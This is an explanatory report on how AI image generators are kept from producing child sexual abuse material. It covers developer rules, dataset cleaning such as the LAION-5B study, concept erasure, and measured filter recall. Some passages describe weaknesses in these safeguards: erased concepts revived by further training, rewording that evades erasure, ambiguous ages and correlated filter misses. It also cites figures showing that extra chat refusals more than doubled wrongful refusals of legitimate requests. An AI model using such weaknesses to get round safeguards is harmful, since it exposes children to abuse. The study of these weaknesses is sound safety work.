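We can therefore learn little about one set of rules from evidence about the other. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, partly because parents received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. But ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay. The rating is a serious criticism of OpenAI's protections for teenagers, but not evidence that ChatGPT produces CSAM.

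### What developers must do, and what OpenAI only advises

OpenAI's usage policies also apply to developers who build apps on its models. OpenAI makes these developers responsible for ensuring that their users obey the law, including laws against child sexual abuse. According to OpenAI's 2025 statement, tools aimed at minors may not allow sexually explicit or suggestive content. OpenAI expects developers to ban any user it notifies them has tried to generate or upload CSAM, and developers who let a persistent pattern of such attempts continue can lose access.

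Since November 2026, a service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models has also needed prior approval, though an ordinary app that uses a model for one of its features does not need it.

Most of the practical steps for developers are only advice. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, part of the November 2026 release, provides a checklist for preventing, detecting, responding to and reporting CSAM. Much of the checklist is things to "consider", and OpenAI says the checklist is not a universal standard of care. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also describes the identifiers that let OpenAI tell an app's users apart as "recommended" but "not required".

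Developers can therefore choose their own safeguards. An app with no CSAM detection breaks no specific rule in the guidance, but its developer is still responsible if a customer uses it to make abusive images. This flexibility is sensible for a text tool that summarises invoices but harder to justify for an image editor, where OpenAI could reasonably require hash matching of uploads as a condition of access.

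The guidance fills some of the gaps in the blueprint. OpenAI advises developers of riskier products, which include image generation and editing, to consider assessing risks before launch and again whenever a high-risk feature changes. OpenAI also recommends layered detection, which may include hash matching, and regular measurement to find gaps.

In its general safety advice, OpenAI also recommends that developers red-team their apps, but testing for CSAM exposes them to the same legal risk that OpenAI wants a safe harbour to remove. The usage policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing" of OpenAI's services. A small developer can safely check whether the report button works and whether accounts can exceed their limits, but not whether the image model would produce CSAM.

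### Example: a small image-editing app

Suppose two founders run an app in which customers upload a photograph and describe the change they want, and OpenAI's image model makes the edit. The founders decide to follow the whole checklist.

To prevent abuse, they ban child sexual exploitation in their terms of service and add a report button, with someone checking the reports. They require customers to log in so that every upload is linked to an account. If a girl writes that someone has posted a sexual image of her on the app, they direct her to NCMEC's Take It Down service or, in the UK, to Report Remove.

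The founders also send OpenAI an identifier for each customer. Before each request, the app runs the customer's email address through a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking string. The same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can see that forty suspicious requests came from one person without learning who that person is. If OpenAI reports a problem with that string, the founders can find the matching account in their own records. Without the identifier, OpenAI would have a harder time separating one customer's misuse from everyone else's activity, and the whole app might lose access.

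Changing one letter of an email address completely changes its hash, whereas the hashes used to recognise abuse images are designed to stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Hashing an email address gives only limited privacy, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A random account number would be safer and would meet OpenAI's request for a unique string.

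The founders compare each upload with fingerprints of known CSAM before sending it to the model. They need both matching software and a list of fingerprints, and some suppliers provide only one. The IWF's Image Intercept, a matching service for eligible small businesses, requires little technical skill. NCMEC offers several lists, including one for AI-generated CSAM.

Developers need a classifier to detect new images, and they could easily make the mistake of relying on OpenAI's free Moderation API. The API checks text and images for harmful content, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. If a customer uploads an abuse image with the instruction "make it brighter", the API won't flag the request under this category, because the words are harmless and the image isn't checked for it. OpenAI warns that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection and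 recommends classifiers from Thorn and Google.

The founders plan their response by writing down who reviews a flagged image, who covers for that person at weekends, and who can close an account. They also decide in advance how to contact the police if a child seems to be in immediate danger. For the review, they could use Coop, a free tool from the non-profit ROOST that also sends reports to NCMEC.

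**Report.** The founders register with NCMEC before launch so that they don't have to do so after finding their first abuse image. Registration may also help with detection. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI gives its new CSAM image classifier only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. The founders therefore need to set up review and reporting, the last two steps of the checklist, before they can finish the second step, detection.

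The founders' reports should include the file, the account details, and the IP address and device identifier if they have them. They cannot leave reporting to OpenAI because the app sends it only a hashed identifier. OpenAI may be able to report what someone requested, but the founders hold the email address that could help the police find that person.

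## How is a model trained not to produce abuse material?

OpenAI's usage policies govern what people may ask for, but a model's ability to comply with a forbidden request depends on how its developer built it. The developer can remove abuse material from the training data, train the model to refuse prohibited requests, and try to erase a concept the model has already learned.

### Cleaning the training data

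Suppose a company wants to train an image model on a billion captioned pictures from the web. It first excludes websites known to host CSAM. It then checks the remaining pictures with hash matching and a classifier, discards any they flag, and reports apparent CSAM to NCMEC. If the pictures came from a public dataset, Thorn advises the company to alert the dataset's curators too.

A model trained on CSAM may reproduce a particular victim's abuse or generate abusive content in response to an innocent prompt. Thorn also expects clean training data to make it harder for offenders to adapt a model for abuse.

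### The LAION-5B study

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the best-known measurement of CSAM in such data comes from a public dataset. LAION-5B, released by the non-profit LAION, was a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web. Each link came with a caption and automatically generated scores, including an estimate of how likely the picture was to be sexual. Developers used the links to download the pictures. Parts of the dataset were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image generators.

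Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for abuse material. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harm on online platforms. Private researchers may not go looking through CSAM, so he needed a method that did not require him to view the pictures. He described it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

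1. Thiel selected entries that LAION's own scores marked as probably sexual and sent their links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully look at the pictures and discard false alarms.
3. He used the confirmed matches to find entries with similar content, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. PhotoDNA checked these for known CSAM, and a Thorn classifier looked for new material among the rest. The Canadian Centre reviewed the highest-scoring pictures.
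4. He compared exact fingerprints already stored in the dataset with NCMEC's list, which caught identical copies of known files.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that he examined more than 32 million entries. Those entries were under 1% of the dataset, although he had deliberately chosen the most suspicious part. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, so developers who downloaded the pictures earlier may have trained on material he could not examine. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he found.

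The validated cases amount to roughly one entry in 5.8 million. Thiel thought they probably had some influence on Stable Diffusion's ability to produce CSAM, especially where the same picture appeared repeatedly and reinforced the image of a specific victim, but he did not conclude that such a small share explained that ability. A model could also produce CSAM by combining what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sexual activity.

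LAION had tried to filter the data with its own software and a list of keywords. Thiel argued that LAION could have removed all known CSAM by working with a child protection organisation from the start. Developers could also have avoided most of the CSAM he found by excluding pictures that LAION's software had scored as very likely to be sexual, but the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on those pictures.

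LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the dataset's entries with more than 16 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre, as well as hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. Anyone who compared the two versions could have obtained a list of links to abuse material, so LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries to hide which links were illegal.

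LAION's comparison, which flagged 2,236 links, could find only material that its partner organisations had already catalogued. It also relied on exact fingerprints, which no longer match if someone has resized or compressed a picture. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, and cites the number to refute claims that the dataset had many thousands of links to CSAM. The comparison was too limited to support either conclusion. The cleaned release is free of the files on the partners' lists, but it may still contain other CSAM.

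Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but also wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That same week, the AI company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but this could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

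### What companies have found since

Google and OpenAI have since told Bloomberg that scans of their training data turned up potential CSAM, which they reported to NCMEC, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Meta said it scans its data but did not comment on whether it had found any. Anthropic also scans its data and said it had reported none.

Amazon made 1.1 million reports in 2025, far more than anyone else. The company said that it had removed the material before training, that nearly all of it came from external data, and that none of it was AI-generated. Its software had matched the pictures against hashes of known CSAM, but with a deliberately loose threshold that produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC can't tell how high that percentage is because, as it told Pfefferkorn in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*,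 Amazon's reports contained neither the files nor their hash values. Amazon responded in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the detail needed for action.

A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning data, since the developer loses only one picture out of billions to a false alarm, but it is poor for reporting because every false alarm takes up investigators' time. Amazon could have discarded everything its software flagged and reported only the closer matches, with the files attached.

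The other companies' reports were more useful. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that these companies sent very few reports, but included details that police could act on. NCMEC's 2025 figures include about 12,000 training-data reports from companies other than Amazon, about 1% of Amazon's total. Report counts do not show whose data was cleanest.

### Why removing CSAM is not enough

Image models can combine concepts they learned separately. For example, a model can draw an astronaut riding a horse without ever having seen such a picture. For the same reason, a model trained only on ordinary pictures of children and legal adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM.

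Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated the mechanism with harmless images. They trained image models on photographs of blonde people and, separately, photographs of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained no such picture. They could do this only after training on enough examples of each, which suggests that a developer might prevent some combinations by making one of the concepts rare enough in the training data.

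This is why Thorn advises developers of open models to keep children and adult sexual content apart in training data. For models that make people in pictures look younger, it recommends using no adult sexual content.

A developer has to choose which ingredient to remove:

- **All people.** In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a model without pictures of people and then could not get it to draw any. Most customers would find such a model useless.
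- **Adult sexual content.** This costs little if the developer already bans pornography. But software has to decide what counts as sexual, and medical pictures and art make this difficult. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures with high scores for sexual content, yet other researchers later found that the models could still generate explicit images.
- **Children.** Age under 18 is a clearer criterion, although software often misjudges it. The model loses an ordinary subject that parents, teachers and illustrators want to depict.

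Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested removing pictures of children from training data. They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best method combined a model that examines both picture and caption with a long list of keywords. It found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also wrongly flagged 35% of those without. When the researchers applied it to a collection of 2.3 million pictures, it removed 27% of them and still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children.

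The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. Since testing with CSAM would be illegal, they tried to generate a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. They measured security by how many attempts someone needs to have a 95% chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

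1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, so more than a fifth of attempts succeeded. The success rate would have to fall to about three in a million before someone needed a million attempts. A filter can therefore noticeably reduce a model's success rate and still leave the model easy to misuse.

The one large effect of filtering was that judges thought the children in the filtered models' pictures looked around 15 on average, instead of 7 or 8. This could make a model less useful to some offenders, but a 15-year-old is still a child.

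The filtered models also got worse at some harmless tasks. One had more trouble drawing a playground, probably because most playground pictures in its dataset had contained children. Mothers looked older, and women sometimes looked more like paintings than photographs. A more precise filter fixed some of these problems and caused others. But a standard measure of overall image quality changed little in most tests, so the damage was mainly to subjects related to children.

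Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering offers limited protection to closed models. They expect it to work worse in commercial models, whose much larger datasets would contain more pictures of children that the filter missed. But glasses are an imperfect substitute for sexual content, and the researchers did not test removing adult sexual content, which a company that bans pornography would be more likely to choose. They also tested each model without the additional filters and account monitoring that a company would use. If filtering forces an offender to make ten attempts instead of two, the company has more chances to notice.

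### Refusal and safe completion

After a model has learned from its data, the developer can train it further to refuse prohibited requests. For this refusal training, the developer writes or collects such requests and pairs them with replies that decline. People or another model then grade the model's answers to new requests, and further training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The examples also need to include harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones, such as a parent's question about a rash in a toddler's nappy area. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions a child's body.

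A model trained in this way strongly tends to refuse, but it may still comply with an unfamiliar request. Kale and colleagues point out that developers' example prompts may not resemble what offenders write. Few organisations have access to real offenders' prompts, so the training may be least effective against them.

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to decline. This works badly when an innocent person and an offender might ask the same thing. For example, a worried mother may ask how abusers win children's trust. A refusal wouldn't help her, but a detailed answer could instruct an abuser.

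Safe completion training instead focuses on the model's answer, penalising harmful content and rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within that limit. The model might tell the mother which warning signs to look for, how to raise the subject with her daughter and whom to call, without describing an abuser's technique step by step. No partial answer to an explicit request for CSAM is acceptable, so the model should refuse and perhaps point the user to a service for people worried about their own behaviour. Safe completion therefore mainly improves how the model handles ambiguous requests.

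OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists safe completion and deliberative alignment among the company's new training methods. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The document does not explain either method or report how well they work against requests for CSAM.

These methods suit models that can reply in words. In a chatbot, the language model can decline a request before the system generates an image. A simple text-to-image model can't decline and turns every prompt into an image, so researchers have looked for ways to make it unable to generate certain kinds of images.

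### Removing a concept from a finished model

If a developer discovers a problem after training, the most thorough remedy is to clean the data and retrain the model from scratch. This can be extremely expensive, and a company that built its product on someone else's model may not have the data. A cheaper alternative is concept removal, also called concept erasure or unlearning, which adjusts an existing model so that it no longer draws a chosen subject but still draws everything else.

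Many methods change how the model connects words to pictures. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that early ones weakened the model's response to a particular prompt or changed the layers that link text to visual features. If the target were "dog", the altered model might respond with a picture of an empty lawn. Later methods cover more related words and train the model against prompts designed to bring the subject back.

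With this approach, the model may still retain information about what a dog looks like, even if the word "dog" no longer produces one. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that methods tied to specific prompts often fail when a user expresses the same idea in different words. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests inputs other than text, which many removal methods ignore, and cites evidence that a small amount of further training can revive a supposedly erased concept. It concludes that current methods mostly disrupt the link between text and image instead of fully removing the concept.

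Researchers also know too little about the side effects. According to *Beyond Text Prompts*, most tests focus on whether the target is gone and do little to check whether the model can still draw similar but harmless things. This would be a serious gap for child safety. Before using a method that stopped a model from drawing CSAM, a developer would need to know whether it also stopped the model from drawing a child at a swimming lesson.

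Both 2026 papers propose improved methods that may make removal more durable. But Kale and colleagues argue that developers need a guarantee that abuse images in the training data have no effect on what the model produces, and that reducing the probability of harm is not good enough for CSAM. This standard is very demanding, and a model that met it could still combine children with adult sexual content if it had learned about both.

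Concept removal is therefore most useful as an additional safeguard in a model that the developer runs on its own servers, where users cannot freely retrain the model and filters can catch some of the requests that concept removal fails to stop.

### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it loses these other layers of protection, and further training can undo the model's refusals. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, and that most models offenders have optimised to produce it are also derived from them. They consider making models resistant to harmful retraining among the most urgent research problems.

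Cleaning the training data is a more lasting safeguard than training a model to refuse, because switching off a filter can't restore pictures the model was never trained on. But an offender can supply the missing material through further training. After Creţu and colleagues trained their filtered models further, people needed about as many attempts to get a picture of a child wearing glasses as they did with the unfiltered models.

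The same researchers also tested what would happen if filtering were perfect. They chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after a version of Stable Diffusion was trained, so the training data could not have included it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection against misuse of this kind.

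That conclusion applies to people willing to retrain a model. Clean data can still prevent a model from memorising the abuse of real victims, and it makes misuse harder for someone who just downloads the model and types a request. These are good reasons to clean the data of an open-weight model, but cleaning doesn't make it safe to release a model that can easily learn to produce CSAM.

For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues suggest a stricter test, that adapting the model for abuse should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. Current models fall far short of this. Some researchers are working on models that lose their abilities when someone retrains them for a forbidden purpose. But building in this resistance often requires training on the forbidden task itself, which the law generally rules out for CSAM. Kale and colleagues would like a method that prevents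 a model from learning about children and adult sexual content together but still lets it learn about either one alone, and they found hardly any research on this.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) confirms that the company does the data cleaning it promised in 2024. It also says that the company trains its models not to generate harmful text, images, audio or video.

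OpenAI describes cleaning the training data as an initial step to keep a model from developing the ability to produce CSAM "in the first instance". Research on concept combination shows why this step may not be enough. Neither OpenAI's description of the step nor *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* mentions separating depictions of children from adult sexual content. OpenAI may do this without saying so, or may describe it elsewhere.

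The two documents also omit how much suspected CSAM OpenAI found, what share its detectors miss, and whether it cleans data differently for its open-weight models. OpenAI has published test results for its image model, which the next section covers, but they cannot show how much of the protection comes from cleaning the training data.

A company can disclose more without helping offenders. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) reports that Runway uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training data. Runway gives no error rates, and outsiders cannot check the claim, but customers and regulators can at least see what the company tries to exclude.

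## How do the filters around a model work, and how much do they catch?

Training makes a model less likely to produce a forbidden image but can't rule it out, so companies also filter what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's image generator, contains unusually detailed measurements of such filters. OpenAI published it on 21 April, two weeks after the blueprint.

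### One request, step by step

Suppose a father uploads a photograph of his daughter on a beach and asks ChatGPT to remove the strangers behind her. The request goes through these steps:

1. A text classifier checks the request before it reaches the image generator. If the words appear to violate OpenAI's policies, ChatGPT refuses and the generator never runs.
2. A "safety reasoning model" checks the text and the photograph that go into the generator. If either appears to violate policy, it stops the process.
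3. The generator makes the edited picture.
4. The same safety reasoning model checks the finished picture, and blocks it if necessary before the father can see it.

OpenAI also scans uploads for CSAM, which the next section covers.

The father should get his picture, but each check can stop a different kind of abuse. The text classifier stops openly abusive requests before the system generates an image, but it cannot assess what the image will look like. The photograph also needs checking because the same words can be harmless or abusive depending on what it shows. An instruction to change the clothes is unremarkable for a photograph of a shop mannequin, but not for one of a child. The final check can catch what the first two miss.

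OpenAI trained the safety reasoning model to reason about the company's content policies, so the model can in principle use context, such as whether a drawing of a child's body comes from a medical leaflet.

OpenAI was checking outputs by March 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o, although the blueprint does not explicitly recommend doing so.

### The April 2026 test

To test the filters, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies. The prompts covered every category it tracks, including violence and sexual content. An automated grader judged each resulting image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image violated policy. OpenAI then checked which violating images each of the two layers of filtering would have caught. The results for the two layers are directly comparable because they are based on the same images.

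OpenAI tested the product's standard instant mode and its thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. Thinking mode initially produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
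| Violating images caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating images caught only by the prompt layer | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Violating images caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating images missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Attempts that ended safely | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

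The filters' recall, the share of violating images they catch, is 96.1% in instant mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. The 99% in the last row is higher because it also counts harmless images as safe, whether or not a filter would have reacted to them. In instant mode, 78% of the images were harmless, even though OpenAI had designed the prompts to produce violations.

The image layer is stronger than the prompt layer, but the two work better together. In instant mode, 87 violating images would have reached the user with the image layer alone. Adding the prompt layer cut this to 27.

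### What a second filter adds

If two filters fail independently, a miss by one tells us nothing about whether the other will miss too. We can then multiply their miss rates to find the share of violating images that should pass both. In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 of 685 images and the prompt layer missed 156:

(87 / 685) × (156 / 685) = 2.9%

In thinking mode, they missed 107 and 242 of 464:

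(107 / 464) × (242 / 464) = 12.0%

The observed figures, 3.9% and 12.5%, were both slightly worse. Independent filters would have let through about 20 images instead of 27 in instant mode, and 56 instead of 58 in thinking mode.

The filters do worse than this calculation predicts when they tend to miss the same images. In instant mode, the prompt layer missed 23% of all violating images but 31% of those that the image layer also missed. The evidence for this overlap is thin, because chance could easily account for the two extra images in thinking mode, and the seven extra in instant mode are borderline.

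A second filter is useless if it misses the same images as the first. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of 1,000 violating images. If they fail independently, about 10 images get past both. If they miss the same images, 100 get through. Each filter's recall is 90% in both cases, so a company has to test the filters together to know how well they protect its users.

OpenAI's two layers are probably close to independent because one checks text and the other checks images. But both apply the same company's policies, and any kind of abuse missing from OpenAI's training examples could get past both. Age is another likely weak point. If a request does not mention age and the person in the image could be 17 or 20, neither layer has much evidence of the person's age.

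The automated grader may also miss some violations. It then counts the image as safe, and a filter that missed the same image is not recorded as having made an error. Running the grader ten times reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes it makes every time. The true number of violating images that passed both layers could therefore be higher than the 27 and 58 that OpenAI counted.

### Why thinking mode's filters catch less

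Violating images got past every filter in 0.8% of all attempts in thinking mode and 0.9% in instant mode. The rates were similar, even though the filters performed much worse in thinking mode, because the model produced far fewer violating images in that mode. OpenAI attributes this lower output to safe completion training.

OpenAI does not explain why recall fell, but safe completion is a plausible reason for that as well. The most blatant requests are presumably the easiest for both the model and the filters to recognise. Once the model has turned those into harmless pictures, the remaining violations come mostly from requests whose harm is harder to spot. This fits the fall in the prompt layer's recall from 77.2% to 47.8%. Other explanations are possible, such as thinking mode failing in different policy categories.

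If this explanation is right, the model's own judgement is another safeguard, but it misses some of the same things the filters miss. If the filters had caught the same share of violating images as they did in instant mode, only about 18 of thinking mode's 464 would have got through, instead of 58. Thinking mode cut the rate of violating images to less than a third, but the overall rate of violating images getting past the filters barely changed. A company that measured only how often thinking mode produced violating images would greatly overestimate how much safer the product had become.

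### The cost in harmless requests

A filter can reach perfect recall by blocking everything, so we also need to know how many acceptable requests it stops. OpenAI does not report this for Images 2.0, though it did for the GPT-4o image generator a year earlier, in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).

OpenAI tested that product first with only the filters on prompts and outputs, and then with the chat model also able to refuse a request before calling the image generator. It used conversations from outside testers who had tried to bypass the safeguards, and prompts that reflected real use.

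| Test and safeguards | No violating output | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, filters only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Outside testers, filters and chat refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Realistic prompts, filters only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Realistic prompts, filters and chat refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' conversations, chat refusals cut the failure rate by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled the rate of wrongful refusals, from 5.9% to 14.4%. On realistic prompts, chat refusals made little difference to either rate. The additional wrongful refusals therefore seem to affect mainly people whose legitimate requests resemble prohibited ones, such as a nurse who needs an illustration for a leaflet on nappy rash.

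A company may reasonably accept many more wrongful refusals to prevent one image of child abuse than to prevent one unflattering picture of a politician. Readers can't see this tradeoff in results that combine all categories. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator, reports results for each category separately. OpenAI generated test videos with a version of the model that puts helpfulness first, then checked which ones the filters would block. The filters blocked 96.0% of violating videos in the category of adult nudity and sexual content, and 98.4% when the video used a person's likeness. They let through 96.2% and 97.6% of the acceptable videos in those categories, respectively.

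Sora's filters check the prompt, the video frames and a transcript of the audio, and OpenAI also runs dedicated CSAM classifiers on finished videos. If someone uploads a picture that appears to show a minor, the system applies stricter thresholds to any video based on it. OpenAI's results do not show how much these additional measures catch.

### What the figures show about children

The results for Images 2.0 and Sora 2 do not include a separate figure for sexual content involving minors. The Images 2.0 test combines every policy category, and Sora 2's sexual content results concern adults. OpenAI says it runs additional evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but its Images 2.0 report omits their results. The legal limits on such testing do not prevent OpenAI from publishing the results it has.

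We therefore can't conclude that OpenAI's filters catch 96.1% of attempts to create CSAM. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI has extra safeguards for this category, or lower, because the filters have to judge age as well as sexual content.

The GPT-4o addendum reports the closest thing to a child-specific result. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic pictures of children, so it needed a classifier to recognise them. In a test set that included 1,113 such pictures, the classifier found about 1,080 (97% recall) and missed about 33. It also wrongly flagged roughly 270 other pictures, which put its precision at 80%. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, and it correctly labelled only 78% of realistic pictures of adults.

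This was a sensible balance for a rule about editing, since a false alarm only blocks an edit to a photo of a young-looking adult. But the classifier detects whether a picture shows a child and can't tell whether it shows abuse. Its recall shows how well OpenAI could enforce one precaution in early 2025, but doesn't measure how well it could catch abusive pictures that the model creates from text alone.

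OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, gives results for each policy category, comparing two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. By then, OpenAI had added a check that considers the uploaded picture and the instruction together, which should help with edits that look harmless when each is considered separately.

| Model | Unsafe images shown, all categories | Unsafe images shown, "Sexual" category |
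|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 0.52% |

These percentages are shares of all the prompts, including those that led to harmless images. None of the differences between the models is statistically significant, so the apparent steady progress could be due to chance. The sexual category also seems to have had few prompts. The smallest test set that fits all the published percentages is 193 prompts, and at that size the three models would have shown four, two and one unsafe images. With so few failures, any of the true rates could easily be twice as high as the published one.

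Images 2.0 did worse here than in April, when 0.9% of attempts in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode produced a violating image that neither layer caught. OpenAI does not explain the change. The prompts or scoring may have differed, so we shouldn't treat the percentages from either test as fixed properties of the product.

The results also suggest that filters matter more for sexual content than for most other categories. In the sexual category, the safeguards blocked 89% of Sunburst's attempts and 10% ended in a harmless image, compared with 22% and 77% across all categories. Some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless images if OpenAI had let them through. Still, the model itself seems to provide little of the protection, which would be a serious problem if someone could run it without the filters.

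OpenAI does not report results for minors separately here either. The "Sexual" category may include them, and there is an "Abuse" category, but the results do not show how many prompts in either concerned children. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6, so the September results no longer describe the newest version.

### From the test to ordinary use

OpenAI stresses that its test prompts do not represent ordinary requests. Most people never try to make a forbidden image, so the share of violating images should be far below 22% in practice. But even a tiny failure rate matters, because people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

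Suppose, for illustration, that the generator drew one violating image for every million of these. It would draw 4,000 a week, and filters with a recall of 96.1% would let through about 160. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rate, because the company has published an estimate of recall but not the number of attempts. Recall may also differ in practice, since the violating images people attempt may be easier or harder to catch than those in the test.

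### What other developers publish

Other large developers also describe layered filters, but their reports on several recent models contain no comparable measurements. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions filters on prompts and outputs. Microsoft tested the model in adversarial scenarios and found its safety "broadly consistent with the prior model version", but the card gives no figure for either version, so the comparison is of little use.

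Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists child sexual abuse material among the content that the company's policies aim to prevent, and safety filtering among its protections. It compares the model's image quality with that of several competitors and includes margins of error, but gives no results for the filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a video generator, mentions "advanced production filters" but doesn't explain what they check or how often they fail.

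Some companies say they test specifically for child safety. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes child safety evaluations by specialised teams that worked independently of the developers. McDowell reports that Runway tests its models across text, images, video and audio before release, "to the extent legally permissible". These commitments are useful, but customers also need the results to compare products.

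OpenAI publishes more about its filters than its competitors do, but this does not show that its filters are better. A company with stronger filters and a less detailed report would look worse. Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar point about the software that detects CSAM. OpenAI's classifier has much lower recall for images of Black children, but outsiders cannot tell whether other companies' classifiers do better, because those companies do not publish model cards for them.

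Outside testing can provide some of the missing evidence. *A Safety Report* compares two image generators on T2ISafety, a public set of test prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. Both had particular trouble with violent and disturbing content.

The two products also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro often altered prompts to produce safer pictures, much as OpenAI's thinking mode does. Seedream relied on blocking, and when a request got past its filters, the picture was often highly toxic. Altering the prompt can still limit the harm after a filter fails, a second safeguard that a product relying on blocking lacks.

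These scores cannot be compared with OpenAI's 99%, because the tests used different prompts and standards of judgement. A fair comparison would run the same prompts through every company's product and count both the violating images that got through and the acceptable requests that the filters blocked.

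## How well can software recognise abuse images nobody has catalogued?

The filters on an image generator check the images it produces. Companies also receive images made elsewhere, including abuse images that no child protection organisation has seen before. Hash matching can't find these, so companies rely on classifiers, whose accuracy was almost entirely secret until November 2026.

### Why hash matching misses new images

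OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends a type of hash matching called perceptual hashing, which records a picture's overall visual pattern instead of its exact data. In a simple version, the software shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares. It writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, producing a 64-digit fingerprint. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, while unrelated pictures would differ in about half. The software reports a match when few enough digits differ. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is more elaborate, but it also needs a catalogued picture to compare with.

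A newly generated abuse image has its own pattern of light and dark, so its fingerprint is usually no closer to those on the list than an ordinary photo's would be. This is true even if the image shows a known victim, because the pose and surroundings are new. Accepting looser matches doesn't solve the problem, because the software would start flagging unrelated pictures, as Amazon's did, long before it could recognise the victim.

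Once a reviewer confirms a new image, OpenAI can block later copies automatically through hash matching, because it checks uploads against CSAM that its own child safety team has flagged as well as against Thorn's library. But an offender can generate another image within seconds, and a classifier or a person has to find that one before hash matching can block copies of it.

### Two ways to build a classifier

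*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting new CSAM. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed CSAM. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, and infer that a picture may be CSAM if it seems to show a naked child.

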